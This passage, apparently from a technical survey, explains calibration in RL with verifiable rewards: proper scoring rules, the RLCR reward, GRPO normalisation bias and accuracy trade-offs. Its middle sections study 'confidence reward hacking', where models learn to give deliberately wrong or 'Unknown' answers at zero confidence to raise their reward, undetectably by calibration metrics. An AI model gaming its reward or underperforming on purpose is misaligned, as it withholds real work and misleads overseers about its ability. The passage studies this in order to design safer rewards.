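The RLVR reward measures whether the final answer is right, so a model earns the most reward it can by always giving its best guess. By that standard, guessing isn't reward hacking. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that when a test tells the model to give its best answer even when unsure, answering can't be a sign of overconfidence.

The confident wording isn't a hack either, because it earns no reward. Developers want both correct answers and honest doubts, but they reward only correct answers. A stricter checker would help if the model were fooling the current one, but it doesn't discourage guessing, because a correct guess is still a correct answer. To discourage guessing, developers have to reward something in addition to correct answers.

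A lucky guess is harder to classify, because whether it counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer meant the reward to measure. If the developer treats a right answer as evidence of sound reasoning, a model that guesses right gets the reward without the reasoning.

### Does the best policy have to be certain?

Ma and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong rewards lead to certainty. They base this on their Proposition 4.1, which states that *any* optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response.

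In their proof, Ma and colleagues treat a policy for one problem as a list of the probabilities of each possible response, which add up to 1. The expected reward is the sum of the probabilities of the correct responses, so it is a linear function of the policy. The possible policies form a simplex, a shape whose corners are the policies that put all their probability on one response. A linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, by a standard theorem of linear programming. They conclude that the optimal policy puts all its probability on one response.

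The theorem guarantees only that at least one corner is optimal. Suppose a problem has three possible responses, of which A and B are right and C is wrong:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every mixture of A and B earns the maximum. The proposition is true only if a problem has exactly one correct response, but a reasoning problem has a huge number of correct responses because any change of wording makes a new one.

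GRPO doesn't break the tie between A and B. If a policy splits its probability evenly between them, all eight rollouts are right, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't change. So a right-or-wrong reward allows collapse onto one response but doesn't require it. Collapse may still happen during training, because early updates raise the probability of whichever right responses the policy happened to sample, and the reward does nothing to restore variety later. Proposition 4.1 doesn't address this, since it covers only which policies are best and not how training proceeds.

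### Proper scoring rules

A reward can discourage overconfidence only if it depends on the stated confidence, but not every such reward works. An obvious penalty, the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), encourages the model to exaggerate. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it loses 0.3 when right and 0.7 when wrong, which averages 0.42. If it states 1, it loses nothing when right and 1 when wrong, which averages 0.30.

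A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which squares the gap. In the same example, stating 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while stating 1 still costs 0.30. For a true probability $p$ and a stated confidence $q$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

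The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$. The second is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so honestly reporting $p$ is always best.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 receives a penalty of about 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, which causes problems when it is part of a reward.

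### RLCR

Damani and colleagues combine the two aims in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Their reward is the ordinary score for correctness minus the Brier score:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
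| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

A model could avoid the Brier penalty completely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. Subtracting the average Brier penalty from $p$, the average reward for correctness, gives

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model earns the most on average by stating $q = p$. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 0.3, but 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27 if it states 0.9. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.

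The same proof works for other proper scoring rules if the reward for a right answer is large enough. When the stated confidence $q$ is low, a right answer gets a larger calibration penalty than a wrong one, because the model was underconfident. The reward for a right answer has to be at least as large as that difference at every confidence level. With the Brier score, the difference is $1 - 2q$, which never exceeds 1. With the logarithmic score, it is $\ln((1-q)/q)$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no fixed reward is enough.

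Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with their ordinary RLVR runs, using 32 rollouts per prompt. The RLCR model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
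| Mathematics | mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little change in accuracy. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the stated confidence now helped separate right answers from wrong ones, which lowering every confidence by the same amount would not have achieved.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Writing an analysis had helped the ordinary RLVR model only slightly on the same questions. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the RLVR model hadn't practiced stating its confidence during training. Tan and colleagues removed that difference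 by having all their models state confidence during training. On Big-Math, the model with the RLCR reward was well calibrated, while the one with the right-or-wrong reward was overconfident.

A separate classifier can do about as well as RLCR on familiar problems. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did better on unfamiliar datasets and needs only one model. The researchers also tried a variant in which they first tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses from DeepSeek-R1. This reduced ECE to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on the other datasets, but accuracy on the latter fell to 43.8%.

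Calibrated confidence can also improve accuracy. When the researchers sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, the RLCR model was more accurate than with a plain majority vote. It was still far from calibrated on unfamiliar questions and sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Being wrong on purpose

RLCR leaves little room for error in the weight given to the Brier score. If a developer doubles the Brier term to improve calibration, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence of 30% earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. The model would earn more, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

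Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. The model collects a calibration reward by giving wrong answers with low stated confidence. It need not intend to do so, since training makes useless answers more common when they score better. Refusals count too if the checker marks them wrong.

The effect on a single GRPO group is easy to calculate. Suppose the model attempts a problem seven times at a stated confidence of 0.3, getting two right and five wrong, and writes "Unknown" at zero confidence the eighth time. These are the advantages without standard-deviation normalisation:

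| Response | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage | Doubled-Brier reward | Doubled-Brier advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.3 | 0.51 | +0.44 | 0.02 | +0.13 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| "Unknown", confidence 0 | 0 | −0.07 | 0 | +0.11 |

With the doubled Brier term, "Unknown" gets almost as large a push upwards as a right answer. RLCR makes it less likely.

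With the doubled term, the average reward for an honest answer is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Giving up completely therefore earns more reward than answering honestly on any question that the model would get right less than half the time.

Failing on only some attempts can also raise the reward. A model with a 20% chance of being right could write gibberish half the time and always state a confidence of 0.1. It would then be right 10% of the time, matching its stated confidence, and its average reward would rise from −0.12 to −0.08. Calibration measures can't detect this behaviour because the model is calibrated. Even a model that always fails and states zero confidence has an ECE of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that total accuracy might not reveal the problem either, since it could keep rising while the model stopped attempting some questions.

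### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence $c$. A right answer earns $f(c)$, and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. They call a scheme non-hackable if honesty is the best policy and an honest model never gains by lowering its chance of being right. They prove that a smooth scheme has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

- At every confidence $c$, the slopes of the two functions balance, so that $c f'(c) + (1-c)g'(c) = 0$. This makes the true probability a turning point of the expected reward.
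- As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises. This makes the turning point a maximum.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The doubled Brier term fails the last condition. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. In RLCR both earn 0, so it just passes. Any weight on the Brier score greater than 1 fails, so RLCR uses the strongest Brier penalty that is safe when the reward for correctness is 1. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward also passes, but only weakly, because stating an honest confidence earns no more than stating any other.

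There is a close connection between these schemes and the penalty in Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Imagine giving the model the same question under many different thresholds, and treating its stated confidence as a decision to answer whenever the threshold is lower. Tan and colleagues prove that a weighted average of the resulting scores is always a non-hackable scheme. They also prove that every non-hackable scheme has this form, apart from constants added to the rewards. RLCR is the case where a threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, so low thresholds count most. A right answer at confidence $c$ then earns

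$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2,$$

which are exactly the RLCR rewards.

Whether giving up is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A penalty with a threshold of 0.75 is supposed to make a model decline to answer when its chance of being right is only 30%. Tan and colleagues also describe schemes that encourage declining at low confidence, for uses where a false answer does more harm than no answer. The doubled Brier term has a similar effect by accident, and it does so during training, when the model has to attempt hard problems to get better at them.

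### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues had tried hackable rewards but didn't show hacking on realistic datasets. Tan and colleagues did, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B and groups of eight rollouts. They used mathematics problems from Big-Math and DeepMath-103K, as well as HotpotQA with passages removed, much as Damani and colleagues had done. Questions that keep both relevant passages count as easy, those missing one as medium, and those missing both as hard. The table shows accuracy after training:

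| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath-103K, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
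| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The modified HotpotQA results fit the theory well. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where giving up most often earns a higher expected reward than trying. The logarithmic score did more damage, as expected, because under it giving up earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

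Another run makes it more likely that the incentive caused the hacking. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19 and set the lowest possible confidence at 1/202. At that weight, hacking increases the reward only at confidences below 1/203, which the model could not state. The hacking disappeared even though the scoring rule was still logarithmic, and accuracy stayed close to its level under the right-or-wrong reward on every dataset.

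The mathematics results are harder to explain. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level with the doubled Brier term. Yet the model trained on correctness alone solved 53% of the easy problems, so on some of them honest attempts should have earned more reward than giving up. Perhaps accuracy was lower early in training, when giving up earned more on most problems, and the behavior then spread to the rest. GRPO would make this hard to reverse, because once all eight rollouts give up at zero confidence, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

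On hard Big-Math problems, by contrast, the doubled Brier term lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, although average accuracy was far below 50%. The average can be misleading because a model that reliably solves a third of the problems and never solves the rest has almost nothing to gain by giving up. An honest attempt with a near-zero chance of success already earns about 0. The gain from giving up is largest at a 25% chance of success, where it is only 0.125. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking appears.

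A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good training either. One such reward, which penalises confident errors almost as severely as the logarithmic score, reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. The theorems show which behaviour gets the highest reward, but not that training will produce it.

Both research groups also removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. Damani and colleagues suggested that this might help the model learn from its most badly miscalibrated answers. Tan and colleagues did it because Bereket and Leskovec had found that the division distorts confidence by itself.

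## How dividing by the standard deviation favours extreme predictions

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. GRPO can still train the model away from that probability, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which depends on how the event turned out. Bereket and Leskovec showed that this division drives predictions towards 0 and 1.

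### The task and the two advantages

Bereket and Leskovec studied questions whose answers depend partly on chance, such as whether an experiment on cells will have a strong effect. Each rollout gives a probability $q$ that the event will happen. The reward is the log-likelihood of the outcome, which is $\ln q$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. All the rollouts in a group are scored against the same outcome.

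Let $p$ be the true probability of the event, and write $r_1(q)$ and $r_0(q)$ for the rewards when it does and doesn't happen. The policy's average rewards in the two cases are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The true advantage of stating $q$ is then

$$A(q) = p\,\big(r_1(q)-\mu_1\big) + (1-p)\,\big(r_0(q)-\mu_0\big).$$

If GRPO only subtracts the group's mean, its average advantage equals this one apart from a constant factor, $(G-1)/G$. With standard-deviation normalisation, the average is approximately

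$$A_{\mathrm{norm}}(q) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\,p\,\big(r_1(q)-\mu_1\big) + \frac{1}{\sigma_0}\,(1-p)\,\big(r_0(q)-\mu_0\big),$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when the event happens, and $\sigma_0$ the same when it doesn't. The approximation assumes large groups, and this version leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ were equal, the division would only change the size of the update. They differ once the policy favours one outcome. Suppose most of its predictions are high. When the event happens, they get similar rewards, so $\sigma_1$ is small. When it doesn't, a prediction of 0.99 gets a much lower reward than one of 0.8, so $\sigma_0$ is large. The division therefore gives too little weight to the penalty for being badly wrong compared with the gain from being right.

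### A prediction of 0.7 against one of 0.9

Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the group states 0.7 while the other half states 0.9.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Spread | Advantage of 0.9, undivided | Advantage of 0.9, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.357 | −0.105 | 0.126 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −1.204 | −2.303 | 0.549 | −0.549 | −1 |
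| Average | | | | | −0.077 | +0.4 |

Without division by the standard deviation, a prediction of 0.9 has a negative average advantage, so training makes it less likely. It gains a little 70% of the time and loses over four times as much the other 30%. With the division, the gain and the loss both have size 1, so only their frequencies matter and the average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The honest prediction of 0.7 has an average advantage of −0.4.

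Dividing by the standard deviation favours the higher prediction almost regardless of how extreme it is. If half the group states 0.99 instead of 0.9, the advantage of that prediction falls to −0.39 before the division but is still +0.4 after it. Switching to the Brier score doesn't help either, because the advantage of 0.9 is then −0.02 before the division and again +0.4 after it.

### The feedback loop

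As predictions become more extreme, the two spreads move further apart, which makes the bias stronger. A result from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, makes it possible to follow this step by step. They proved that in large groups the divided update points in the same direction as an undivided update for an event with a different probability. With two outcomes, that false target is

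$$\tilde p = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}.$$

In the example above, it is 0.91 instead of 0.7.

The formula becomes simpler when the policy's predictions all lie close to some value $m$. Under any smooth proper scoring rule, the slopes of the two rewards at $m$ are in the ratio $(1-m)$ to $m$, by the first of Tan and colleagues' conditions for a safe reward. The spreads are in the same ratio, so

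$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

In other words, the odds of the false target are the true odds multiplied by the odds the policy already gives. For a true probability of 0.7, this gives:

| Predictions lie near | $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ | False target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.700 |
| 0.700 | 2.3 | 0.845 |
| 0.845 | 5.4 | 0.927 |
| 0.927 | 12.7 | 0.967 |
| 0.967 | 29.6 | 0.986 |

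A policy that starts by predicting 0.5 gets the correct target and moves towards it. When its prediction reaches 0.7, the target has risen to 0.845, and the target remains higher than the prediction all the way to the top of the scale.

Bereket and Leskovec had found the same pattern by simulation, using a true probability of 0.7 and groups of 1,000. When the policy spread its predictions evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, the advantages divided by the standard deviation were about right. They were too high for overconfident predictions when the policy's predictions were concentrated near 0.7, and the error was larger when they were concentrated near 1. The Brier score gave a similar pattern. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that all strictly proper scoring rules would too, but did not prove it. The odds formula supports their conjecture for policies whose predictions lie close together.

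The false target can be less extreme than the truth. For example, if the policy's predictions lie near 0.3 and the true probability is 0.7, the target is 0.5. Ye and colleagues show that with three or more outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. It always sharpens the forecast if the likelier outcomes have smaller spreads.

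### The two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first used synthetic data with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories and gave each category its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. To keep reasoning and wording from affecting the result, they used a "language model" that was only a table of adjustable probabilities for choosing one of 99 tokens, from 0.01 to 0.99, in each category.

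In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on results from real biology. An earlier study had used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to turn down about 2,000 genes in cells, one at a time. The model had to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, and answer with a number from 1 to 99. Half of the dataset consisted of strong effects, and they tested the model on genes that it hadn't seen in training.

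| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | Synthetic: AUROC | Synthetic: accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | CRISPR: AUROC | CRISPR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic data, GRPO training led to predictions of 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. True rates above one half average about 0.75, so a prediction of 0.99 is about 0.24 too high on average, which matches the measured ECE. GRPO didn't hurt accuracy, which depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, but it lowered AUROC by giving the same prediction to categories with true rates of 55% and 95%.

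PPO and RLOO serve as controls because neither divides by the standard deviation. Both were well calibrated, even though they estimate the baseline in different ways. Clipping doesn't explain GRPO's miscalibration either. On the synthetic data, GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239 with one update per batch or ten, and with a clip range of 0.2 or 0.001.

The CRISPR result is somewhat harder to interpret. The researchers tested the other three algorithms at epoch 15 of 16, where validation reward was highest. They tested GRPO at the same epoch to see where its predictions would settle, although its validation reward had started to fall early in training. Stopping the GRPO run sooner would probably have produced a better-calibrated model. The run also used groups of only four, far smaller than the theory assumes, but the predicted overconfidence still appeared.

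### The same effect in forecasting

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had reported the effect three months earlier in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the Brier score as the reward. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its predictions were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. After GRPO without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. Extreme forecasts are right for some questions, so these shares don't measure calibration directly. But it is hard to justify the probability of 1 that the model gave straight after writing "unless I'm missing something".

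Ye and colleagues ran a larger test with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched dated news articles before forecasting. They trained it with and without dividing by the standard deviation, under two scoring rules. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Reward in training | Brier score, with division | Brier score, without division |
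|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, slightly better than the model trained on the logarithmic score with the division.

The first row overstates the effect on calibration because unusable forecasts count as the worst possible score. The model trained with the division gave 121 of these out of 3,188 forecasts, against 3 for the other model. Without them, the gap shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.04. In the second row, both models gave few unusable forecasts, and the gap stays at about 0.09 when they are excluded. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs, the division still did significant harm under either reward, but it had no significant effect on how often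 the model's top choice was right. Most of the harm was to how well the stated probabilities matched actual frequencies, and the forecasts had become too sharp.

### Why this doesn't explain overconfidence in mathematics

Dividing by the standard deviation rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the rollouts within a group. In forecasting, the harm comes from combining groups with different outcomes. The division reduces the relative weight of the groups in which the event doesn't happen, which should count heavily against an overconfident prediction.

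A mathematics problem has the same right answer every time, so there are no groups with the opposite outcome for the division to down-weight. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the stated confidence doesn't affect the score either. The division still changes how much each question counts. On very easy and very hard questions, nearly all the rewards are the same, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. Liu and colleagues call this the question-level difficulty bias.

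This bias is easy to exaggerate. Verma writes that the formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided". That is true of the single odd answer in such a group, but not of the group as a whole:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer, divided | Same, undivided | Total of positive advantages, divided | Same, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +0.88 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
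| 2 | +1.73 | +0.75 | 3.46 | 1.50 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

An evenly split group still produces the largest total push with the division, consistent with Bay and Yearick's proof that the size of the update grows with the spread. But the division raises the push from a group with one right answer from 44% to 66% of the push from an evenly split group.

Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximises an arcsine transform of the expected reward instead of the expected reward, which is another way to describe the bias. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $s$, this amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$ when groups are large. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which is 2 at a solve rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%, so a small improvement at 5% counts more than twice as much as the same improvement at 50%. The function keeps rising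 until $s = 1$, so the best policy for any one problem is still to solve it every time.

The division could still affect confidence indirectly. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 with the division and −0.88 without it. This larger penalty may make the policy's samples agree sooner in training, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure confidence.

There is also direct evidence that overconfidence has another cause. Damani and colleagues describe removing the division as part of their general training set-up, so their ordinary RLVR runs apparently omitted it too. Those runs still produced a model that was almost totally confident on every HotpotQA question. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes confident wrong answers as a problem of GRPO-like algorithms in general, including in mathematical training, where Bereket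 and Leskovec's argument doesn't apply.

It does apply once the reward includes stated confidence, as in RLCR. Imagine many problems that look equally hard to the model. On each one, all its rollouts agree on an answer, and that answer is right for 70% of the problems. If half the rollouts on each problem state a confidence of 0.7 and half state 0.9, the average advantage of stating 0.9 is −0.02 without the division and +0.4 with it, as in the earlier Brier example. Groups that contain both right and wrong answers are less of a problem, because the rewards for both are divided by the same standard deviation.

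### Whether to keep the division

The main argument for the division is that it keeps updates a steady size. Turtel and colleagues warn that removing it makes training more sensitive to outliers, although the Brier score limits this because it can't exceed 1. The model they trained without the division developed a different fault, in which some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments. They added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign-language passages and missing explanations. With a further 100,000 training questions, this model reached an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for the market's prices.

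The division can also speed up learning. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), which trains models to make a second attempt after a failed one, the division helped all three training methods learn a maze task from fewer samples, so the paper's other experiments use it too. This is compatible with Bereket and Leskovec's result, since success at a maze doesn't depend on a stated probability.

Stability can also be a reason to drop the division. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) removes it because the rewards in a forecasting group can be nearly equal, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. If seven rollouts state 0.70 and one states 0.71, the 0.71 rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 when the event happens, the same as the only correct answer among eight attempts at a mathematics problem would get. Without the division, it gets about +0.01.

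Work that trains models to state their confidence has largely dropped the division by the standard deviation. Damani's group took the idea of dropping it from Turtel's group, and Ye and colleagues left it out of their main runs. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also left it out in *TTCL*, a method for calibrating a model on questions without known answers, and cited Bereket and Leskovec's work as the reason.

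Dividing advantages by one number for the whole batch may be a compromise. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually normalises advantages over a whole batch rather than over each question. This would keep the overall size of updates steady, and it should avoid most of the bias, because groups in which the event happened would have the same divisor as groups in which it didn't.

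## Whether calibration costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the tasks used in training. Ma and colleagues found a larger loss with the same reward. They argue that the loss is structural, because improving an overconfident model's calibration works against improving its accuracy. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimisation (DCPO), trains the answer and the stated confidence with separate rewards.

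Two other groups have since run both methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, with mathematics problems from the same collection. They are Fan and colleagues, who also trained on code, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The table shows accuracy after training:

| Tests | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | DCPO |
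|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics sets | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, seven mathematics sets | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, four code sets | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, eight mathematics sets | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, eight general sets | 43.9% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

RLCR reduced accuracy in two groups' runs and raised it slightly in the third group's. Model size may also affect the result. In Fan and colleagues' single runs on smaller models, RLCR was more accurate than plain GRPO at 1.7 billion parameters (49.4% against 46.0%) and matched it at 4 billion.

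Part of RLCR's accuracy loss in Ma and colleagues' table comes from the prompt. Their GRPO model scored 60.4% when they asked only for an answer, but 57.4% when they also asked for a confidence, as they did with the RLCR model. RLCR scored 0.9 points below the lower figure. It was ahead on three of the five benchmarks and behind on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. The largest gap was on the 2024 AIME, where GRPO scored 40.0% and RLCR 32.8%, a difference of about two problems. However, the GRPO model had not been trained to state a confidence, which may have lowered its score, and the DCPO model stated one without losing accuracy. So RLCR may reduce accuracy in this set-up, but probably by less than the headline difference.

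### The gradient-conflict argument

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises some quantity fastest. Ma and colleagues compare the gradient for accuracy with the gradient for calibration on a single problem. Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\varphi$ be the confidence that goes with the response. The accuracy gradient makes responses with above-average $R$ more likely. The calibration objective compares the model's average confidence $c$ with its success rate, so in an overconfident model its gradient makes responses with above-average $\varphi$ less likely. They prove that

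$$\langle \nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}},\ \nabla J_{\mathrm{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi).$$

The left side is the inner product of the two gradients. When it is negative, a small gradient step towards one goal moves the model away from the other. On the right, $\ell$ is the calibration loss, whose slope is positive when average confidence exceeds the success rate. The proof assumes that correct responses come with higher confidence than incorrect ones, which makes the covariance positive.

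Suppose half of a model's responses to a problem are right, and it states a confidence of 0.9 after right answers and 0.8 after wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, far above its success rate of 0.5. If training raises the share of right answers to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.86, further from the original success rate of 0.5. Making low-confidence responses more common would lower the average, but those responses are more often wrong.

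The conflict disappears if either condition fails. An underconfident model needs higher confidence, and producing more correct answers raises it, so the gradients align. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the covariance is zero and the two goals don't interfere. If wrong answers have higher confidence than correct ones, reducing the share of confident responses also reduces errors. The zero-covariance case is realistic, since the stated confidence of Ma and colleagues' GRPO-trained model had an AUROC of only 0.53. However, that figure pools many problems, while the proposition concerns one problem at a time.

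The proof also has a gap. In the example, the success rate rose too, from 0.5 to 0.6, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.35 to 0.26. Ma and colleagues include the success rate in their calibration objective but treat it as fixed when they take the gradient. If it can move, and the loss is the squared gap, the inner product becomes

$$2(c-p)\,p(1-p)\,(1-d),$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $d$ is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since $d$ can't exceed 1, this is never negative in an overconfident model. The conflict therefore depends on holding the target still.

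RLCR changes how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one, because it scores each confidence against that response's own result. Its Brier penalty widens this gap when confidence is above 0.5 and narrows it when confidence is below 0.5. At confidence $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.4 at 0.2. A model that is rightly unsure about hard problems therefore has less incentive to solve them. This could explain why the accuracy losses in Ma and colleagues' results were concentrated on the AIME, though GRPO's division by the spread of rewards would undo much of the effect.

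### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Liu, Wang and Xu (2025) had already claimed in *C2GSPG* that the goals of accuracy and calibration always agree when rewards are right-or-wrong. They measure confidence, $c$, as the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which adjusts the response's probability for length. A calibration term pushes $c$ towards 1 for a right response and towards 0 for a wrong one. For a response with reward $r$, the direction of the policy update depends on $r - m$, where $m$ is the group's mean reward, and that of the calibration update depends on $r - c$. Both differences are positive for a right response and negative for a wrong one.

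The two theorems are compatible because they use different targets. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and gives one of its right answers a confidence of 0.9. C2GSPG compares 0.9 with that answer's result, 1, and raises the confidence. Ma and colleagues' objective compares the average confidence with the model's success rate, 0.5, and lowers the average if it is above that.

With graded rewards, C2GSPG's two terms can push a response's probability in opposite directions. If a response has a reward of 0.5 in a group averaging 0.3, the policy term pushes its probability up. If its confidence is 0.8, the calibration term pushes it down. Liu, Wang and Xu switch off the calibration term in such cases. On logic puzzles with four reward levels, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to 79% accuracy and an ECE of 0.126, compared with 38% and 0.497 for GRPO.

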